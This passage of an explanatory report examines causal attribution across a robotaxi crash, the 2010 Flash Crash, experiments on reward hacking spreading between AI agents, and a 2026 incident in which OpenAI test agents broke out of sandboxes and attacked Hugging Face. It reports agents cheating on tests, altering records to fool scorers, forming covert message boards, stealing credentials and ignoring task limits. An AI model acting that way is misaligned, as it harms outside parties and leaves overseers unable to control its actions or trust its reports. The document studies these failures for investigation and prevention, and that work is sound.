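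The estimate holds the car's distance from the child fixed, but a different speed would also have changed where the car was when she stepped out. A slower car would have been further back, so she might have crossed before it arrived, and a much faster car might already have passed. Fixing the distance lets an investigator test whether the car's speed made the danger worse, without the effect of lucky or unlucky timing. However, the resulting scenario no longer describes a whole journey that could have happened.

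In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, defends the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, pointing out that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. Riggs and Koopman could both be right, because Riggs compares the car with ordinary drivers and Koopman with careful ones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* treats Koopman's standard as stricter even than a comparison with a human who is always attentive and never tired.

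RSS would not settle the dispute. It requires a car to allow for pedestrians it can't see, but only those moving at a reasonable speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The Waymo might have had to slow down if a regulator had decided that cars outside schools must expect a running child. Otherwise, it could have followed the rule and still hit her.

Waymo says ReD can model a driver who anticipates danger, which is what Koopman asks for. But Schumann and colleagues write that their model needs more work on pedestrians who step into the road and on people hidden behind objects, and the Santa Monica crash involved both.

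### How would everyone else have reacted?

Changing one driver's behaviour would usually change other people's too. Suppose that in the real crash C swerved out of the way and F, the driver behind, drove on. In the simulation, an attentive driver takes C's place, brakes early and stops. If the simulation replays F's recorded path, F may drive through C's stationary car. The analyst could leave F out, but might then miss a new collision. The analyst could also replace F with a reference driver, but the answer would then depend on a second model.

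Waymo has used the second approach. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) looks at moments when a human safety driver took control of a test car, and simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't, using models of human collision avoidance to determine how other road users respond. In the published version of the model behind ReD, the simulated driver assumes that other vehicles won't react to what it does. This assumption matters little when a child runs out a few metres ahead, but a lot in a line of traffic. If an analyst has a 90% chance of predicting each driver's reaction correctly, the chance of getting three in a row right is about 73%, assuming the errors are independent. Engineers who replay a failed task with AI agents have a similar problem.

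### Who owns the model?

In the Santa Monica case, Waymo operated the car, recorded much of the evidence, built the model and published the result. Waymo also employs four of the seven people who wrote the paper by Schumann and colleagues. Outsiders have little way to check the 14 mph figure, though Waymo's involvement doesn't make it wrong. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

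Waymo has released the research code for its newer model under a non-commercial licence. Researchers can use it for benchmarking in publications, but it is less clear whether an expert paid by an injured cyclist could use it in a lawsuit. The expert would also need the sensor logs to reproduce what a driver could have seen.

The NTSB is in a better position, because it has video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. It had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026. It could run the simulation from several starting points, including the moment the car left the school, and show how the result changes.

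## What happens when automated systems react to one another?

In D's accident, two drivers reacted to car A, and it is already hard to simulate what one more driver would do. In financial markets and in teams of AI agents, many programs react to one another at once, and each reaction becomes an input for the others, so a small disturbance can grow much larger. An investigator has to find out both what started the chain (the *trigger*) and what made it grow (*amplification*). One of the best-studied examples happened years before there were agents built on language models.

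### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' share prices, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, note that no economic news could explain the swing.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint reconstruction five months later. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account at length. In Eastern time, the sequence was as follows:

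- **2:32 pm.** A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares. The program aims to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
- **The next few minutes.** High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, absorb the first sales along with other buyers. Some of these are arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They buy E-minis and sell shares at the same time, which spreads the selling to the stock market.
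- **2:45:28.** The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remain, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and then begins to rise.
- **2:40 to 3:00.** Buyers of many individual shares and funds also become scarce. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Falling prices set off many small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level.
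- **3:08.** The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price.

The 9% rule made the selling program sensitive to other programs. High-frequency traders quickly resell what they buy, often to one another. If a contract passes through five of their accounts, it adds five contracts to the trading volume, although nobody has bought it to hold. The selling program responded only to volume, so this trading made it sell faster.

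### Was the sale large enough to matter?

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that news outlets widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the firm said the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

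To judge the sale's effect, it is more useful to compare its size with the number of contracts short-term traders were willing to hold than with the day's volume. Much of that volume came from these traders, who held contracts only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They found that the 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and that they and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. The first 35,000 contracts of the sale were almost six times that combined maximum, so a sale that was small relative to the day's volume could still overwhelm the traders who usually buy from sellers until other buyers arrive.

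CME Group's point about the rising market is harder to answer. After the pause, the program sold about 40,000 contracts under the same rule and the price still rose, so the sale was not enough to cause a crash by itself. It could still be a but-for cause, because a but-for cause can depend on other conditions to produce harm. The figure of less than 5% suggests that by the steepest part of the fall, most of the selling came from people and programs reacting to what had already happened.

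### Did high-frequency traders change their behaviour?

Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in price with changes in each trader group's holdings. The relationship during the crash was the same as on the previous three days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for the slower intermediaries. Shortly before the trading pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell further.

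In an earlier draft of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings could be right, because an unchanged policy can become harmful when circumstances change. Driving ten metres behind the car in front, for example, may be safe in slow traffic but is dangerous at high speed. In the later version, they draw no causal conclusion from the comparison, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

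The study has two other limits as evidence about the crash. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of it, so the two don't independently confirm each other. Its data also cover only completed trades, so they leave out cancelled orders, which became central to a criminal case.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. His program kept four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program modified its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash and sold only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the market until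 they were cancelled at 2:40.

The government argued that Sarao's orders helped create an imbalance between sell and buy orders, that the imbalance helped drain the market of buyers, and that the lack of buyers helped cause the crash. Arkansas Online reported that the CFTC's head of enforcement called him "a significant factor in market imbalance". The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, describes the imbalance as one cause among others.

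Every link could be true even if Sarao's orders were not a but-for cause of the crash, as the dog-bite and bomb example showed. According to the complaint, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by more than two to one by early afternoon. If the ratio was exactly two to one, removing his 20–29% of the sell orders leaves 1.4–1.6 to one, so the market would have been lopsided without him. However, this calculation leaves out anyone who sold or stopped buying because of the orders he displayed, and he displayed those orders to influence them.

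Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing could have caused the crash, or that the crash was a foreseeable result of it. Their alternative explanation, quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, is existing market conditions combined with a large sale carried out in "a particularly dislocating manner". The timing gives them some support, since the spoof orders disappeared before the steepest part of the fall. Sarao also used his program on more than 400 days, nearly all without a crash, but this is less persuasive because the same reasoning would rule out the large sale as a cause. Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*.

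Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had spent four months in jail. Spoofing is illegal whether or not a crash follows, so his conviction doesn't establish what caused the 2010 crash.

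### Which explanations compete?

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the chain. The large sale could have started the crash and high-frequency trading could have worsened it, in a market already short of buyers because of the European debt crisis. Spoofing could have made buyers even scarcer. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) describes a feedback loop in which a burst of activity leads trading programs to make more decisions in less time, which produces more activity. It adds that spoofers exploit this loop.

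Accounts of the crash conflict on two points. The first is whether the futures market caused it. CME Group (2015) maintained that both it and the regulators had concluded that the market did not, which is hard to reconcile with a joint reconstruction that starts with a sale of futures. The second is whether Sarao's share of the imbalance made any difference. As WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) explains, nobody can fully reconstruct the events of that day, so nobody can establish what would have happened without his orders.

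### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Researchers can rerun AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Vaid preregistered all 17, fixing the design and main analysis in advance.

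Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

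The cheats in those teams arose naturally, so some other factor, such as a problem that was easy to cheat on, might have affected both the first cheat and the later ones. In other experiments, Vaid gave fresh copies of one model the same problems and varied only the record they saw. The table shows how many agents cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
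|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which may explain the high starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents that read this sentence cheated without seeing anyone else's work. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

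Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. A second is that a cheat shows them code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Agents can still see that code when the cheat is labelled "rejected", even though the label removes the permission.

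Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, three rounds after the first cheats appeared, 30% of the other agents cheated when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% did when the honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

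### Who influenced whom?

Suppose one gpt-5.6-luna agent cheats after seeing that a teammate's cheat was accepted. We know from the experiments that seeing such cheats influences agents in general, but this agent might have cheated anyway.

The figures in the table put limits on that possibility. Of 100 such agents that see one accepted cheat, about 96 cheat. Without seeing it, about 44 would have cheated and 56 would not. So between 52 and 56 of the 96 cheated because of what they saw. The chance that any one of them cheated because of the teammate's cheat is therefore between 54% and 58%, which is barely enough for a civil court that uses a "more likely than not" standard. For gpt-4.1 the chance is at least 90%. Neither figure shows which agents the cheat influenced, and both apply only if the agent under investigation was working in conditions like those of the experiment.

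The same calculation would be unreliable for the networks' 44% and 2%, because Vaid varied how the agents were connected and what warnings they received, but did not choose which agents had a cheating neighbour in each round. An agent might cheat first and influence its neighbour, whose cheating then counts as exposure when the first agent cheats again. Seeing neighbours fail could also affect whether an agent cheats, since 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

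Outside a laboratory, agents may also choose what they are exposed to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in the 2026 incident involving 1,200 agents, an agent was unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

An investigator who knows that an agent copied somebody may still be unable to name a single source. If two neighbours posted similar cheats, removing either one would probably have changed nothing, because one example is usually enough. As with the match and the lightning, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each neighbour a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

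### A small trigger and a large harm

Suppose each contract somebody sells leads other traders to sell *r* more, on average. Those sales lead to *r* × *r* more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total number of contracts sold, including the first, averages 1/(1 − *r*).

| *r* | Total sales |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The other sales would not have happened without the first, so the first is a but-for cause of them all and therefore an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition. But whether there are 2 sales or 100 depends entirely on *r*, which reflects how the programs work and how many buyers are willing to hold what they buy. Halving the first sale halves the total, while lowering *r* from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the total by nine-tenths. If *r* is 1 or more, the selling continues until something like a five-second pause stops it.

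Vaid's network experiments show the same thing. With one planted cheater in both conditions, cheating after three rounds was two and a half times as common when the honest agents didn't post warnings as when they did. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

For this reason, the most useful fixes may leave the trigger unchanged. After the crash, CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets and to ban "stub quotes", which had let valuable shares sell for as little as a penny. Vaid suggests marking an agent's work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

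The same party can also be responsible for both the trigger and the amplification. The mutual fund company's program probably started the Flash Crash, and its 9% rule then made it sell faster as other programs traded more. The program would have stopped selling as the market fell if it had been given a minimum price. A court could therefore find that selling 75,000 contracts was reasonable but that selling them without a minimum price was careless.

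## How was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident traced through 1,200 agents?

Vaid could rerun agents and change what they saw, but investigators of a real incident have only the records of a single run. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. About 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Investigators had to work out which agents, messages and human decisions had made a difference.

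The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but the agents could reach an internal server that they used to install software packages. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

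### From a missing file to a break-in

The break-in lasted three days, but the events that led to it began two months earlier. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | They reach the internet through the server | Around this time, a team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
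| 26–27 June | They gain administrator rights on the server | After an alert, responders find that agents in an ExploitGym run are using the server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy use makes the server unavailable | Responders discover the compromise and rebuild the server, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | | Staff resume the tests |
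| 8 July | They regain internet access and set up new message boards | |
| 10 July | One finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them | |
| 11–13 July | They steal more credentials from inside Hugging Face, run commands on its servers and download four private code repositories | |
| 19 July | They take control of a group of computers inside OpenAI | After another alert, staff begin to stop the tests |
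| 20 July | | Staff connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The messages from May and June no longer existed when the agents started again in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the main July board to an agent that was stuck on an impossible task and worked out for itself that it could leave messages on the server. Any influence of the earlier messages on the later ones probably came through training, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was in use.

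If an account begins on 8 July, the triggering act is a stuck agent's request for help. That account leaves out the June alert and the decision to resume the tests, much as Cruise's shortened video left out the car dragging the pedestrian.

### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face detected the break-in and investigated it without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the intruder's actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model powered it.

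OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI treats as a separate chain of events from the Hugging Face attack. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the discovery took a week.

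The agents had been keeping files in somebody else's account on an outside storage service. When OpenAI's responders searched those files on 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company. Three details then matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.
- The same storage account appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
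- So did the network name of OpenAI's package server.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned of its role by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

The three matches link the two sets of records, but they are not equally strong evidence. The server inside OpenAI is the strongest, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to involve it. The other two are weaker because some of the Hugging Face credentials used in the attack were on the public internet, where any attacker could have found them, and the login for the storage account had also leaked.

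Hugging Face could see from its logs what the intruder did on its servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' traces, which could show which agent had acted and what it had written in its reasoning.

### Following messages from agent to agent

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from about 1,300 traces and over 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

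A message shows what one agent told the others but not who acted on it, while a trace shows what a single agent read, wrote and did next. The researchers had AI analysts pick out the most important messages each agent had written or read, and match the writers with the readers. These matches let the researchers follow an assignment from one agent to the next. The analysts also scored, from 1 to 5, how much each reader changed course after reading a message. But a high score doesn't show that the message caused the change, because the agent might have been about to change course anyway.

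The first set of traces was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and matched only three of those 15 to agents in the traces. OpenAI searched more carefully and matched six. An investigation that stopped there could have attributed too much of the attack to the agents that happened to be in the set.

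OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied about 1,200 traces that contained the board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analysts found the exact action behind 93, linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not identify the author of one. METR concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The sample supports "over 95%" fairly well, because if missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of those messages only about 4% of the time. Many traces had gaps, so METR estimates that the traces captured only a bit over 90% of the activity.

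The researchers also had to estimate when each step happened, because the traces gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date and time on its computer, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again ten steps later at 10:10, the fourth step after 10:00 is assigned the time 10:04.

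To check this method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The tests over-represented stretches of a trace where known times were close together. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

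That is precise enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack after a breakthrough, but perhaps not to show which of two agents had an idea first. One act of tampering appeared to predate the message board, but METR thinks that timing is a mistake.

### How far did one agent's influence reach?

About ten hours after the main board began, another agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived and took over the founder's notes. It had a much larger computing budget and became a coordinator, mostly assigning work on ways to fool ExploitGym's automatic scorer. METR estimates that the agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

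The agents that took on this work often passed parts of it to others. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the joint report, includes a tree of these assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. An agent that received an assignment did not necessarily carry it out.

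The attack on Hugging Face spread much further. METR found that over 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined it. Participation rose steeply from about 20% once an agent had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Some agents may have taken part only briefly.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat. So the board would not necessarily have turned nine out of ten agents into attackers. METR could not run an experiment like Vaid's with the research model because OpenAI had shut the model down and restricted access to it.

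The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why they joined. An AI analyst tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several tags allowed for each:

- 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks.
- 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 mentioned helping other agents.

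METR did not have time to check these tags closely. If they are roughly right, the board influenced most agents by showing them that the attack was possible, and orders mattered less. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the study to 26 June–13 July and agreed with the researchers on seven questions, mostly about the agents. The study did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. METR says its report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that its editing decisions were affected by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting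 outsiders in.

Forlini adds that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt it gave the agents. METR only summarizes the instructions, saying they told agents to use the specified flaw and no other.

In at least 96 traces, or about 7%, agents had altered the record so that an action or its result did not match what had happened. They did this to fool the scorer, and rarely wrote about deceiving people. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but better falsifications would be harder to find. The message board may not be intact either, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages.

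METR had to rely on AI analysts because three people could not read 1,300 very long traces in six days. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. When an agent gave a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the analyst's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR did not notice the analysts lying, but it is not confident that it would have.

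These problems affect some findings more than others. It's fairly certain that a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's logs recorded the attack independently. Conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain, since they depend on one AI system's reading of another's reasoning.

### Testing the candidate causes

**Impossible tasks.** Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, these were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Without such tasks there would have been far less activity on the board, and perhaps no attack, so they are a likely but-for cause. OpenAI had some warning, because ExploitGym had estimated that 30–40% of the targets might be impossible to exploit in the intended way.

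Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Their mistake is probably another but-for cause of the attack, but telling agents that cheating works would be a bad way to prevent another one.

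OpenAI's report describes agents that were looking for solutions, while METR's report concludes that most were trying to learn how to trick the scorer. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

**Shared credentials.** OpenAI had given its agents the same login for the package server. They used it to build the first message board and, in June, to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the login from new tests after the outage, but within a day of the tests resuming, the agents had set up a new board without it. The shared login helped cause the events of May and June, but it was at most an indirect cause of the July attack. The shared server is a better candidate for the attack's cause, because the agents used it both to exchange messages and to reach the internet.

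OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data with one another without permission. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original instead and got a high score.

This evidence of a general tendency makes it more plausible that training was an actual cause of the attack, but doesn't establish it. A better test would give the same tasks to a version of the model trained without those episodes. The research model ran 95% of the attackers, but that doesn't settle the question because the figure also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not unique to one model.

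*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, mentions media reports that OpenAI had received a warning about its training approach. Such a warning would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, though it would not prove that training caused the attack.

It's hard to show that the 27 June advice not to stop the run made a difference, although it looks like the most obvious mistake. The outage interrupted the agents a week later anyway, and the rebuild erased their messages. Stopping the run would have changed little unless it had also led OpenAI to investigate further. It's much easier to show that the decision to resume the tests was a but-for cause, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the tests that began on 7 July.

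By then, people at OpenAI had at least twice seen agents exchanging messages, in late May and late June. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. If they had, they might have delayed the restart. As with the lift bridge in *Kinsman*, people failed to act on information that could have prevented the harm.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That suggests the lack of such monitoring was another but-for cause, although OpenAI expanded the system with this incident in mind.

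The attack would probably have happened without the coordinator, which had little to do with starting it. The board's founder prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, and another agent found them and discovered how to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A third agent was the first to run commands there.

Agents also tended to come up with the same ideas separately. Another message board was in use about five hours before the main one, and two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently. If one agent had failed, another might soon have succeeded, as with Suzy and Billy's rocks.

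METR's analysts identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack itself. All eleven had stopped running by early 12 July, yet other agents copied Hugging Face's source code the next day. This suggests that the attack could continue without the eleven, though they had already gained access by then. An investigator can avoid diluting responsibility among 700 agents by treating OpenAI's launch of the tests as a single act.

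### Rogue agents or management decisions?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from one another. It calls the incident a "warning shot" about AI agents that can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". None of the four patterns covers OpenAI's own conduct, but OpenAI admits in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

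Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue" hides decisions by management. In their view, the incident was a series of conventional operational failures. Staff saw warning signs in May, let a run continue in June and resumed testing in July, days after agents had taken over a server. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start from these decisions, because an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. The FTC, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are now looking into the incident.

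Some details of this criticism are wrong or misleading. Nguyen and colleagues link the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert in June, but METR counted them on the July board. The 64-day sequence of failures they describe runs from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last version of the research model still running, but OpenAI had begun to stop the ExploitGym tests on 19 July.

Their main point doesn't depend on these details. No human directed the attack, but people chose the tasks, the computing budgets, the shared server and the restart date, and any of these choices may have been negligent.

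But Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they treat a model's outputs as simply the result of human decisions. An investigator who ignored the agents' reasoning could not explain why they chose Hugging Face, and would have little idea what to change in training. Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it decided to, but while they were running they got past several barriers it had expected to hold.

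The published evidence covers the agents much better than the staff. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' reasoning in detail, but most public information about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. Official investigators may be able to demand documents showing who received the June alert, what they knew about the messages in May, and who approved the restart. They could also question the three researchers who, according to Nguyen and colleagues, lost their jobs at OpenAI after raising alarms about its internal processes.

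## Can the agent and step that caused a failure be found automatically?

METR's researchers had more traces than they could read themselves. Developers have a smaller version of this problem whenever a team of AI agents fails at a task and somebody has to find out where it went wrong. In *automated failure attribution*, a program reads the trace of the failed run and names the agent and step responsible.

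Researchers have mostly tested such programs on wrong answers to questions, not on injuries. But someone investigating an injury also needs a short list of steps to examine first.

### Which step should the program name?

Suppose a team of five agents has to invite guests to an event in a hall with 200 seats.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the hall's capacity and tells Checker to compare the figure with the venue's website |
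| 2 | Researcher | Reports 300 seats without looking it up |
| 3 | Writer | Prepares 300 invitations |
| 4 | Checker | Approves them without opening the website |
| 5 | Sender | Sends them |

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive error. Correcting step 2 would have given Writer the right number, and correcting step 4 would have caught the wrong one. Both qualify, so the decisive error is the earlier one, made by Researcher at step 2.

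*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. After step 2, Checker could still have saved the event, and doing so was its job. That chance disappeared at step 4, so Checker is at fault under this definition. The old legal doctrine of last clear chance worked similarly.

Both definitions need some interpretation. Zhang and colleagues assume that once a mistake is corrected, the later steps are corrected too. Taken literally, this assumption makes almost any first mistake decisive. If Planner had misspelled the hall's name and Researcher had understood it anyway, correcting the spelling and everything after it would also produce a success, so the misspelling would count as decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lets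 the rest of the run unfold in response to the correction, which is closer to the but-for test. Researcher would still have reported 300 seats, so the misspelling would not count.

Chen and colleagues' formula has the opposite problem, because it requires every feasible continuation to fail. Sender might have noticed that 300 was suspicious, so strictly, failure wasn't inevitable until the invitations went out. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering which agent had the job of catching the mistake. Their definition therefore depends on the agents' instructions and actions.

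### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues created *Who&When*, a set of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The runs came from 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these, each for a single question, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, as a general-purpose team. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or nearly half an hour per run.

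Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model find the same agents and steps:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

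The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The agent is easier to identify because one agent usually acts several times. If Researcher caused the failure, a program that picked the wrong one of its messages would still get the agent right.

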